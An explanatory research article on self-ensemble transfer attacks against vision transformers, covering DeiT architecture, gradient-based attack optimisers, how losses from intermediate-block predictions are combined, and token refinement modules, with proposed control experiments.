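# Self-ensemble attacks on vision transformers: using intermediate-block predictions to fool unseen models

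## What is a transfer attack, and why did vision transformers look like poor sources for one?

A self-ensemble attack slightly alters an image so that classifiers mislabel it. The attacker takes a class prediction from each of several stages of one vision transformer and optimises the alteration against all of these predictions together. The aim is to also fool other models, whose internals the attacker has never seen. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* after noticing that ordinary attacks computed on vision transformers, even large ones, carried over to other models less well than they expected.

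### One image through a vision transformer

Until 2020 nearly all strong image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture already standard in language processing, could match them after training on enough data. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence.

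A vision transformer with 16×16-pixel patches divides a 224×224 colour photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 non-overlapping patches. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. The model adds one more vector to the sequence, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the model.

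The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In the self-attention layer, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on their contents. The feed-forward layer then transforms each token separately. Both layers add their output to their input, so a block modifies the tokens rather than replacing them. After the last block, the head, which consists of a normalisation step and a linear layer, turns the class token into one score per category, or 1,000 scores for ImageNet, the photograph dataset used in most experiments in this field. The category with the highest score is the prediction, and the final patch tokens are not used directly to compute it.

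The surrogates in most of what follows are DeiT models, vision transformers that come in tiny, small and base sizes (DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B). All three have 12 blocks, but their tokens differ in length, which gives them 5, 22 and 86 million parameters respectively. ViT-L, a frequent target, has 24 blocks, tokens of length 1,024 and about 304 million parameters.

Every block outputs a class token of the same length, so an attacker can apply the head to an earlier one, as the self-ensemble attack does. But an early class token may not hold much information. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) compared the tokens after each block of several ViTs and found that the class token changes slowly in the early blocks and fast in the late ones, while the patch tokens change little towards the end. Cutting off attention between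 patches in the last few blocks barely lowered accuracy, but doing so in the first blocks lowered it severely. So in these models, the class token collects information late, after the patches have exchanged it.

### Attacks with and without access to the target

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $L$ that grows as the model's confidence in $y$ shrinks, the attacker looks for

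$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attack can change any single colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 16, the usual choice in this literature, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. The untargeted attack considered here succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

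In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can easily work out how to change each pixel from the gradient of the loss. Without the weights, the two broad options are a query attack and a transfer attack. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs, which may be full scores or only the winning label. This can take many queries. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) allowed 10,000 per image for its label-only attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and then applies the finished image to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) uses a strict condition that allows no queries to the target while the example is being made.

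Some attacks combine querying the target with transfer. One attack in Mahmood and colleagues' study collects labels from the target, trains a surrogate to imitate it, and then transfers adversarial images from the surrogate to the target. Naseer and colleagues didn't need to train a surrogate this way because they used public models. Their attacker has no access to the target's weights or answers, but still knows something about the target, since both models sort images into the same categories in the ImageNet classification tests.

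### Four optimisers

The self-ensemble changes what the attacker optimises against. It leaves open how to optimise, and the experiments combine it with four standard procedures.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), on the hypothesis that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes of input:

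$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each colour value's gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the whole budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

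$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. Papers differ slightly on which starting point the name PGD implies. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reserves it for runs that begin from a random perturbation, and uses iterative FGSM for runs that begin from the clean image with α = ε/T over T steps. In the second case the steps cannot add up to more than ε, so the clipping has no effect.

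Running an attack for more steps makes it much better at fooling the surrogate, but often worse at fooling other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate and ε = 16. FGSM, a single-step attack, fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and the older network VGG-16 on 54.6%. Ten steps of iterative FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The usual explanation is that the perturbation overfits to the surrogate, exploiting quirks that other models do not share.

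The momentum iterative method (MIM, also written MI-FGSM) is a remedy for this. Dong and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), accumulate the gradients of earlier steps, each scaled to unit size:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the gradient accumulated from earlier steps carries over to the next one, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to iterative FGSM. Momentum stabilizes the update direction and helps the search escape poor local maxima. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it kept the white-box attack success rate at 99.9% and raised the rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%.

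The fourth procedure, the diverse-input method (DIM), is MIM with random changes to the input. At each step, with probability $p$, the attacker randomly resizes the current image and pads it with zeros at a random position before computing the gradient, so $f(x_t)$ becomes $f(T(x_t))$. Xie and colleagues, who introduced DIM in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), also tried rotation and flipping, and found that resizing with padding transferred best. According to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), resizing can harm transfer when training has already made the surrogate robust to attack, but the DeiT surrogates had no such training. Naseer and colleagues ran PGD, MIM and DIM for 10 steps in their main experiments, with $p$ = 0.7 for DIM.

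### The puzzle of 2021

In a transfer attack, the choice of surrogate model can matter as much as the optimiser. In spring 2021, three groups examined how vision transformers behave under attack, and each included some test of transfer between transformers and convolutional networks.

Mahmood and colleagues began with white-box attacks. At a budget of about 16, both PGD and MIM reduced the accuracy of all three ImageNet vision transformers to zero, so any failure to transfer was not due to a lack of usable gradients. For each pair of models, they then took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and MIM on one model, and recorded the best result on the other. Perturbations from ViT-L fooled the smaller ViT-B on 90.9% of images, but fooled ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, on only 40.8%. Perturbations from ResNet-152 fooled ViT-L on just 22.1%, while the rate between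 two ResNets was close to 90%. Transfer was weak mainly between architecture families, and vision transformers were, if anything, the better sources for attacks across them.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of model size. ViT-B reached 40.1% on ResNet-152, practically the same as ViT-L. The one vision transformer that did clearly worse, at 23.2%, was a version of ViT-L for 512×512-pixel images. It has as many blocks as the ordinary ViT-L, which suggests that resolution, or something that goes with it, is the likelier cause.

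Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported almost no transfer. Perturbations made using a ViT-L cut a large ResNet's accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%, and perturbations made using the ResNet cut the ViT-L's from 86.4% to 85.8%. But the study allowed changes of only one gray level, a sixteenth of the usual limit. Perturbations that small still cut the ViT-L's accuracy to 19.7% when they were made using the ViT-L itself, so the results are fair evidence that the two kinds of model have different weak spots. They don't show what larger perturbations would do.

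In the third study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), Shao, Shi and colleagues tested transfer with FGSM at budgets of up to about 25. They found that examples made on vision transformers fooled other models more often than examples made on convolutional networks fooled vision transformers. They suggest that vision transformers rely less on fine, high-frequency texture, which tends to be specific to one model, so an attack on them has to use features that other models share. Naseer and colleagues nevertheless cite this paper, along with that of Mahmood and colleagues, for the claim that large vision transformers transfer poorly. Shao and colleagues even repeat that description of their own paper in the related-work survey of its revised version. At ordinary budgets, the published numbers firmly established poor transfer from transformers to convolutional networks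 only in the sense that it fell far short of transfer within a family. They gave little evidence that larger transformers transfer worse.

Naseer and colleagues did run a check of their own. They applied MIM at ε = 16 to the last class token of each DeiT model, using 5,000 ImageNet images, and counted how often the target's prediction changed. Some of the resulting fooling rates, in per cent:

| Target | DeiT-T (5 million) | DeiT-S (22 million) | DeiT-B (86 million) |
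|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 45.56 | 45.06 | 44.66 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 47.86 | 47.90 | 47.98 |
| ViT-L | 63.84 | 63.38 | 57.48 |
| ViT-S | 96.44 | 94.22 | 84.74 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 48.44 | 58.86 | 54.40 |

The paper concludes from results on ResNet152 and ViT-L that transfer falls as the source model grows. The decline is real for ViT-L, at more than six percentage points between the smallest source and the largest. For ResNet152 it is 45 images out of 5,000, about what chance could produce, and the other convolutional target in the table shows no decline. With PGD instead of MIM, transfer to ResNet152 rises from 23.98% for DeiT-T to 25.56% for DeiT-B. T2T-ViT-24, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches before its main blocks, was easier to fool with attacks from DeiT-B than from DeiT-T.

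It is still puzzling that DeiT-B, with about 17 times as many parameters as DeiT-T and richer features, gave attackers almost no advantage over DeiT-T against convolutional networks. VGG19, a much older convolutional design, was a slightly better source against ResNet152, at 46.98%, but reached only 12.80% against ViT-L.

If perturbations transfer because models share features, a model with better features should be a better surrogate, but DeiT-B was not. Naseer and colleagues saw two possible explanations. DeiT-B's features might be accurate on clean images but of little use for fooling other models. Or the attack might be weak, because it takes its gradient from the last class token alone and uses what the earlier blocks contain only indirectly.

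## How does the attack make several classifiers out of one vision transformer?

The self-ensemble attack takes the class token that comes out of each block and applies the model's own head to it. This gives a separate prediction at every depth of the network, and Naseer and colleagues treat each shortened network as a classifier in its own right. For a vision transformer with blocks $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and head $h$, exit $k$ is

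$$F_k(x) = h\big(f_k(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n.$$

Here $f_1$ includes the step that turns the image into tokens, and $h$ takes only the class token as input. Exit 12 of a DeiT model is the complete model, and exit 5 is the same model with blocks 6 to 12 removed. The plain attack uses only exit 12.

### Why one head fits every block

The self-ensemble adds no parameters because it reuses the linear layer in the model's head for every block. That layer accepts only vectors of a fixed length, and the class token has that length after every block. In DeiT-B the class token consists of 768 numbers. The linear layer multiplies them by a 768-by-1,000 table of weights and adds one constant per class, which takes 769,000 parameters. Giving each of the other 11 blocks its own linear layer would add about 8.5 million parameters, which would have to be trained.

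Most convolutional networks yield far fewer classifiers this way. ResNet-50 processes an image in four stages, whose outputs have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Its classifier takes 2,048 channels, so it could accept outputs only from the three units of the last stage.

Equal length guarantees that the calculation runs, but the result could still be meaningless. What makes it more than noise, at least in the later blocks, is that each block adds its output to its input. The final class token is therefore a running total:

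$$c_n = c_k + u_{k+1} + \dots + u_n,$$

where $c_k$ is the class token after block $k$ and $u_j$ is whatever block $j$ added to it. Exit $k$ gives the prediction the model would make if all the later blocks added nothing to the class token. If those blocks only sharpen an answer that is mostly there already, exit $k$ will agree with the complete model on most images. If they do the bulk of the work, it will be a poor classifier. Interpretability researchers read the middle layers of language models in the same way, under the name "logit lens".

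The normalisation step in the head shifts and rescales the numbers in the class token to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned gain and offset to each. Class tokens from different depths can differ in overall size, and normalising them removes that difference before the linear layer.

At least one reimplementation leaves out the normalisation step. The file *deit_ensemble.py*, in the code for ViTGuard, a detector of adversarial images, collects the class token after each block of a DeiT-T and feeds it straight to the linear layer. In a standard DeiT, the linear layer was trained on normalised tokens, so the last of the 12 outputs is no longer the model's own prediction. An attack on those outputs differs slightly from the one defined with $F_k$, so a disappointing result with it would be weak evidence against the original attack.

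### Half of the exits can barely classify

Naseer and colleagues measured how often each exit of the pretrained DeiT models predicts the correct ImageNet class. Accuracy is almost zero for exits 1 to 6 (random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%). It then rises towards the last block, where it reaches the model's normal accuracy, which Touvron and colleagues reported in 2020 as 72.2% for DeiT-T and 81.8% for DeiT-B.

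The architecture is part of the reason. When the class token enters block 1, it is the same for every image, and the patch tokens don't yet carry any information about their neighbours. Exit 1 therefore has to classify a weighted blend of 196 isolated patches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the class token changes slowly in the early blocks of ViTs, which is consistent with this explanation.

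Another possible reason for the low accuracy is that an early class token might already contain useful information about the object, but in a form the head cannot use because it was trained only on final class tokens. Low accuracy is consistent with either explanation. The optional token refinement modules address both, since they are trained to adjust the class tokens and also add information from the patch tokens.

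So a DeiT formally yields 12 classifiers, but only about half of them work as classifiers. They also overlap heavily. For example, exits 8 and 9 share eight blocks and the head, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble are separately trained networks.

### From counting mistakes to a loss

The objective that Naseer and colleagues print is a count of fooled exits:

$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max F_k(x') \neq y\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

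The bracket equals 1 if exit $k$ misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise, so a perfect perturbation for a DeiT model scores 12. This count defines the goal, but a gradient-based optimiser cannot maximise it directly. A tiny change to one pixel almost never flips a prediction, so the gradient is almost always zero. At the rare points where a prediction does flip, the count jumps and has no gradient.

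The attacker needs something smoother, and the paper's text speaks of a joint loss over the blocks. That phrase could cover several formulas. The simplest takes the cross-entropy at each exit, which is $-\log p_k$ if $p_k$ is the probability that exit $k$ gives to the correct class, and adds up the results. With that choice, the attack runs as follows:

1. Take a pretrained vision transformer as the surrogate. Set the budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps, and start from the clean image or from a random point within the budget.
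2. Run the current image through all $n$ blocks once and keep a copy of the class token after each block.
3. Apply the head to every copy. This gives $n$ sets of class scores.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of each set against the correct label and add up the $n$ values.
5. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels.
6. Update the image by one step of PGD, MIM or DIM. (DIM's random resizing and padding comes before step 2.)
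7. Clip every colour value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until the steps run out, then give the finished image to the target.

FGSM runs the loop only once. The plain attack follows the same procedure but keeps only the last class token in steps 2 to 4. Adding the losses and averaging them give the same result, because the sign function in the update discards the gradient's overall scale, and MIM rescales each gradient before accumulating it.

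One backward pass is enough for all the exits. It starts from the last class token and works back towards the pixels, adding the gradient from each block's exit when it reaches that block's output. Each exit's gradient passes through its own block and all earlier ones, so block 1 receives gradients from all 12 exits.

The attack appears to use the exits at every block. In an appendix, Naseer and colleagues turn three models into 36 classifiers, 12 from each. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), a paper on a rival attack, likewise describes the method as an ensemble built from the class token at each layer and a shared head. It objects that many vision transformers have too few class tokens for the method. The ViTGuard code also returns a prediction for every block. A commented-out line in that code would have given each block its own classifier.

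When all the exits are included, the weak ones can add little more to the count during the attack, but they can still add to the joint loss. The first six exits of a DeiT misclassify nearly every clean image, so they add almost six to the count before the attack begins. The attack can raise the count much further only through the other six exits. Cross-entropy, however, keeps rising as the probability of the correct class falls, even from 1% to 0.1%. An exit that is already wrong therefore still contributes to the gradient, if anything more than an exit that is right.

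Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used losses that are closer to the count. These are based on the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest wrong score, with a cut-off once the attack has succeeded. Applied to each exit with the cut-off at zero, such a loss would push only on the exits that are still right, so the weak exits would drop out of the attack on most images.

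### Losses, logits or probabilities

How much the weak exits matter also depends on where in the calculation the attacker combines them with the others. Researchers had already faced this choice with ensembles of separate models. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), Liu, Chen and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities and took the logarithm of the average. They wanted targeted attacks that would transfer, since those made with a single model almost never did.

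In the paper that introduced MIM, Dong and colleagues compared this rule with averaging the losses and with averaging the logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. They attacked three of four convolutional networks at a time and tested on the fourth. Averaging the logits gave the highest success rates on both the attacked networks and the one left out.

A case with only two classes is enough to see how the rules differ. Let $m_k$ be the margin of exit $k$, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one. Then

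$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_k}}, \qquad \frac{dp_k}{dm_k} = p_k(1 - p_k), \qquad \frac{d(-\log p_k)}{dm_k} = -(1 - p_k).$$

The minus sign in the last expression means the attacker raises the loss by lowering the margin. The magnitude, $1 - p_k$, is how fast the loss changes as the margin changes. With $n$ exits, the three rules give the following.

The joint loss is the average of the individual losses, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log p_j$. Only the $k$-th term contains $m_k$, so the size of the gradient on $m_k$ is $(1 - p_k)/n$.

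**Averaging the logits** gives the margin $\bar m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j m_j$, which corresponds to a probability $\bar p$, and the loss is $-\log \bar p$. The gradient of this loss with respect to $\bar m$ has size $1 - \bar p$. Since $\bar m$ changes by $1/n$ for each unit of change in $m_k$, the gradient with respect to $m_k$ has size $(1 - \bar p)/n$, which is the same for every exit.

Averaging the probabilities gives the loss $-\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j\big)$. Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of the probabilities in the denominator, and differentiating $p_k$ gives $p_k(1 - p_k)$, so the gradient has size $p_k(1 - p_k)/\sum_j p_j$.

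If three exits assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99 to the correct class, their margins are about −4.6, 0 and 4.6. These average to 0, so $\bar p$ is 0.50.

| What the attacker averages | Size of the gradient on $m_k$ | $p$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.50 | $p$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $(1-p_k)/n$ | 0.330 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Logits | $(1-\bar p)/n$ | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Probabilities | $p_k(1-p_k)/\sum_j p_j$ | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.007 |

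Averaging the losses pushes hardest on the exit that is already wrong and hardly at all on the one that is confidently right. Averaging the probabilities concentrates on the undecided exit. With two classes, averaging the logits always pushes equally on all three exits, whatever they predict. The factor $1 - \bar p$ is the same for every exit and the sign step discards it, so the attack lowers the sum of the margins.

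The imbalance is larger with 12 exits that resemble those of a DeiT. Suppose that the first six each give the correct class a probability of 0.001, as an even spread over 1,000 classes would, and that the other six give it 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. These numbers are made up, but they follow the pattern of the measured accuracies. With many classes, the three formulas still give the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit. If the attacker averages the losses, the six weak exits receive 70% of the total gradient size on these logits, and exit 12 receives about 0.1%. The weak exits receive half with averaged logits and less than 1% with averaged probabilities.

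These shares shift as the attack proceeds. Under averaged losses, if the attack brings exit 12 down from 0.99 to 0.01 while the others stay the same, its share rises from 0.1% to about 10%. An exit gains influence once the attack has fooled it, and keeps that influence. This would waste effort if only the surrogate mattered, but it may be useful in a transfer attack. The target's class boundaries lie elsewhere, so the target could still correctly classify an image that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary.

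Averaging the probabilities shifts the emphasis the other way. Once every exit gives the correct class a low probability, the push on each exit is roughly proportional to that probability. Three exits with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 would receive pushes of 0.165, 0.165 and 0.640, so the attack concentrates on the exit that still gives the correct class the highest probability.

With more than two classes, the rules also differ in which wrong classes they make more likely. If the attacker averages the losses, each exit's gradient raises the wrong classes to which that exit already assigns high probability. For a photograph of a tabby cat, these might be an object with a similar texture at an early exit and another breed of cat at the last exit, and the joint loss would push towards both mistakes at once. If the attacker averages the logits, the exits share one set of probabilities,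 so the gradient raises the same wrong classes at every exit. Exits with larger logits have more influence on which classes those are.

Dong and colleagues' result in favour of logits doesn't settle which rule suits a self-ensemble. Their four networks were all accurate classifiers, so no rule could direct most of the attack at members that were already wrong before it began. That can happen with a DeiT, because half of its exits are wrong before the attack.

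### What reaches the pixels

All of these sizes apply at the logits, at the very end of each exit. The attack changes pixels, and the gradient there is

$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \, \nabla_x m_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the size from the table and $\nabla_x m_k$ describes how the margin of exit $k$ responds to each colour value. The second factor depends on the exit's path through the network, and it can outweigh the first. In the three-exit example, averaging the losses gives the wrong exit 99 times the weight of the confidently right one. If the margin of the confident exit were 99 times as sensitive to the pixels, the two would contribute equally.

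The earliest exits could plausibly differ in that direction, because the class token has taken in little from the patches by then and changing the pixels may barely change it. A large weight on exit 1 would then have less effect than the 12-exit example suggests.

The direction of each exit's gradient matters as well as its size, because PGD moves each colour value up or down according to the sign of the weighted sum of the gradients. Exits whose gradients have the same sign for a colour value reinforce one another there, while those with opposite signs partly cancel. Finding which exits most influence the attack on a given image would require computing $w_k \nabla_x m_k$ for each exit and comparing both lengths and directions.

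## What is token refinement, and what else does it change?

Token refinement adds a trained module after each block to adjust that block's tokens before the head turns them into class scores. Naseer and colleagues added it to the self-ensemble because they suspected the early class tokens hold more information than the frozen head can extract.

### A head that fits only the last class token

Ordinary training shapes the earlier class tokens only through their effect on later blocks, so block 5, for example, doesn't have to store evidence of a cat in the form the classification head needs.

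Suppose a class token had only two numbers and the head based its "cat" score on the first. The early blocks might store evidence of a cat in the second number, and a later block might copy it to the first. Exit 5 would be useless for cats even though the second number held the evidence. A linear layer that swapped the two numbers would fix this.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025), a study of models trained across many separate datasets, describes the usual test for this kind of misalignment. The researcher freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations. If the probe succeeds where the original head fails, the information is present but the head is not using it.

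Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig ran such a comparison on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023). They trained a probe for every token position and layer, using ten images per class. In some inner layers, the probes identified the correct class more often than the model's own class weights did. This is direct evidence of misalignment in a close relative of the DeiT models, though it doesn't show how large the misalignment is in a DeiT.

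In the same study, Vilas and colleagues removed tokens in order of their probe scores and found that the scores did not significantly predict how much each token mattered to the network's decision. A probe can pick up features that separate the classes but that the network ignores. In a transfer attack, disturbing such features may do little to the surrogate's own prediction but could fool a target that relies on them.

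The patch tokens may also provide information. When Vilas and colleagues applied the class weights directly to the patch tokens in the last block of ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of them. Cutting off attention between patches reduced this to 0.12%, while cutting off the patches' attention to the class token made no difference. So the patches build up class information by exchanging it among themselves. However, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that probes trained on individual tokens of a ViT-B/32 perform very poorly. The module pools all 196 patch tokens, so it does not have to rely on any one of them.

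### Inside the module

For block $k$ of a DeiT model, refinement works as follows:

1. Take the 197 tokens that leave the block and set the class token aside. Lay out the 196 patch tokens as a 14×14 grid, with each token at the position of its patch in the photograph.
2. Pass the grid through a residual convolution block, which combines each patch token with its neighbours and adds the result to the original token.
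3. Average the 196 resulting vectors into one.
4. Pass the class token through a linear layer that preserves its length.
5. Add the two vectors and apply the model's frozen head to the sum.

If $c_k$ is the class token, $P_k$ the grid of patch tokens and $R_k$ the convolution block, the refined exit is

$$\tilde F_k(x) = h\Big(W_k c_k + b_k + \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} R_k(P_k)_i\Big).$$

The frozen head limits what the linear layer can do. Leaving normalisation aside, the head multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $V$, so the class token contributes $V W_k c_k$ to the scores. Training can change $W_k$, but each class keeps the weights in $V$ that it had for the last block, so the layer learns to convert the token into a form the head already accepts. In DeiT-S, $W_k$ has 147,456 weights, whereas an unrestricted linear classifier would have 384,000.

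The averaging step also limits how much the convolution can contribute. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so without a nonlinearity, averaging its outputs gives the same result as applying one linear map to the average patch token, except for small differences caused by the border of the grid. The arrangement of the patches can therefore matter much only if the block contains a nonlinearity, as residual convolution blocks normally do.

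### Training and exit accuracy

Naseer and colleagues trained one module per block and froze all the original weights. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and made one pass through the ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Training took less than a day on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Because the blocks and the head stay fixed, changing one module does not affect the other exits.

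Each module adds 1.47 million parameters for DeiT-S, which matches the size of one 3×3 convolution plus one linear layer. With tokens of length $d$, the convolution has $9d^2$ weights and the linear layer has $d^2$, so the total for $d = 384$ is 10 × 384² = 1,474,560. The same formula gives approximate module sizes for the other two models.

| Model | Parameters per module | 12 modules | Original model | Mean gain in exit accuracy (percentage points) |
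|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 0.37 million | 4.4 million | 5 million | 12.43 |
| DeiT-S | 1.47 million | 17.7 million | 22 million | 15.21 |
| DeiT-B | 5.90 million | 70.8 million | 86 million | 16.70 |

Each module is small compared with the whole network, but it is about five-sixths the size of the block it follows, since a standard transformer block has about $12d^2$ weights. Nine-tenths of the module's weights are in the convolution.

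The gains are substantial, but the early exits remain weak. Even if exits 1 to 6, which start near zero, received the entire gain and no other exit lost accuracy, they would average only about 25% for DeiT-T, 30% for DeiT-S and 33% for DeiT-B. The larger gain in DeiT-B may mean that its early tokens hold more unused information, but its modules have 16 times as many parameters as DeiT-T's, which could also explain the difference.

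Vilas and colleagues included a ViT-B/16 with this kind of refinement in their study. In its last block, the correct class ranked first for 79.64% of the patch tokens, against 67.04% in the ordinary ViT-B/16. Its classification accuracy was slightly lower, at 84.97% against 85.69%. We can learn little from this comparison about what refinement does to the network itself, because Naseer and colleagues' recipe leaves the original weights unchanged, and therefore also the patch tokens that leave each block. The difference must come from the module's output or from different starting weights.

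### Better exits or a different surrogate?

Refinement also raised fooling rates in the original experiments, possibly because more accurate exits give the attacker better gradients. But refinement also adds convolutions and many more parameters to the surrogate, and part of the surrogate gets extra training on labelled images. A gain against convolutional targets could come from any of these changes.

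Refinement also changes the gradient's path, because all 196 patch tokens that leave block $k$ now contribute directly to that exit's prediction. This is true even at exit 12, where the original head already fits the class token and there is little accuracy to gain. Refinement could therefore change the perturbation there without improving the classifier.

Other research gives good reason to take this seriously, because changing a surrogate can improve transfer without making the surrogate more accurate. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that partly trained surrogates produced stronger transfer attacks than fully trained ones. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) retrained surrogates on another model's class probabilities instead of single labels, specifically to improve transfer. Awad and colleagues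 found that training on adversarial examples made both convolutional networks and vision transformers better surrogates.

It is less clear why such changes help. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) links transfer to the smoothness of the surrogate and to how closely its gradients resemble the target's, and describes a trade-off between the two. It also notes that researchers had not agreed on how to build better surrogates. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls altering the surrogate a typical approach, and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial augmentation to the surrogates themselves.

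The added convolutions are a more specific concern. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) attributes the low transfer from vision transformers to convolutional networks to their different building blocks, so adding convolutions to a transformer might narrow that gap. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), a paper on radar image recognition, reviews evidence that activation functions and skip connections strongly affect transfer. A residual convolution block normally contains both.

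*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on this point. The study measured transfer in both directions between 69 ImageNet classifiers, using 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8. The basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, best predicted how well attacks transferred between two models. Typical transfer was about 67% between copies of ViT-S that differed only in their random starting weights, about 31% between copies with different training regimes, and about 15% across the 69 architectures. These percentages are converted from the study's logarithmic score. Both architecture and training therefore affect transfer, and refinement changes something about each.

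But refinement changes the architecture only at the exits. When Hwang and colleagues grouped models by transfer, DeiT-S and DeiT-B fell into the same cluster as ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S. Those two models use feed-forward layers instead of self-attention, but they cut the image into 16×16 patches just as DeiT does. The design of the input layer mattered about as much for transfer as basic components such as normalisation and activation functions. Refinement leaves the input layer and all 12 blocks unchanged, and every gradient still passes through them to reach the pixels. A few convolutions at the exits are therefore less likely to turn a DeiT into something like a convolutional surrogate, though they could still have a smaller effect.

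### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Naseer and colleagues compare the plain attack with a self-ensemble that uses the original exits (E) and one that uses the refined exits (RE). These attacks cover three of the four combinations of exits.

| | Last exit only | All exits |
|---|---|---|
| Original exits | Plain attack | E |
| Refined exits | Missing | RE |

Filling the missing cell would require adding a module to the last block only and attacking that single exit. If this attack transferred no better than the plain attack, the module alone would not help at the last exit, and RE's advantage over E would more likely come from the earlier exits. If it beat the plain attack by about as much as RE beats E, the altered surrogate would be enough to explain the gain, without better early exits.

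A second control would drop the convolution and train only the linear layer on each class token, with the same data and number of steps. If most of the gain in fooling rate remained, neither the convolution nor the patch tokens could be its main cause. An intermediate version could add a linear map of the average patch token. This would include patch information without filters that combine neighbouring patches, and so show whether the convolution itself matters.

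Attacking each refined exit separately would show where the gain comes from. If refinement made exit 9 a better source than exit 12, for example, the attacker might not need the ensemble. The test would need to compare each refined exit with the unrefined exit at the same depth, because depth alone could affect transfer.

None of these controls completely isolates the effect of accuracy, because a better-trained module also has different weights. It would help to save the modules at several points during their one pass through ImageNet and check whether fooling rates rise with exit accuracy, since the architecture and parameter count would stay the same. The results with undertrained surrogates suggest that fooling rates might not rise.

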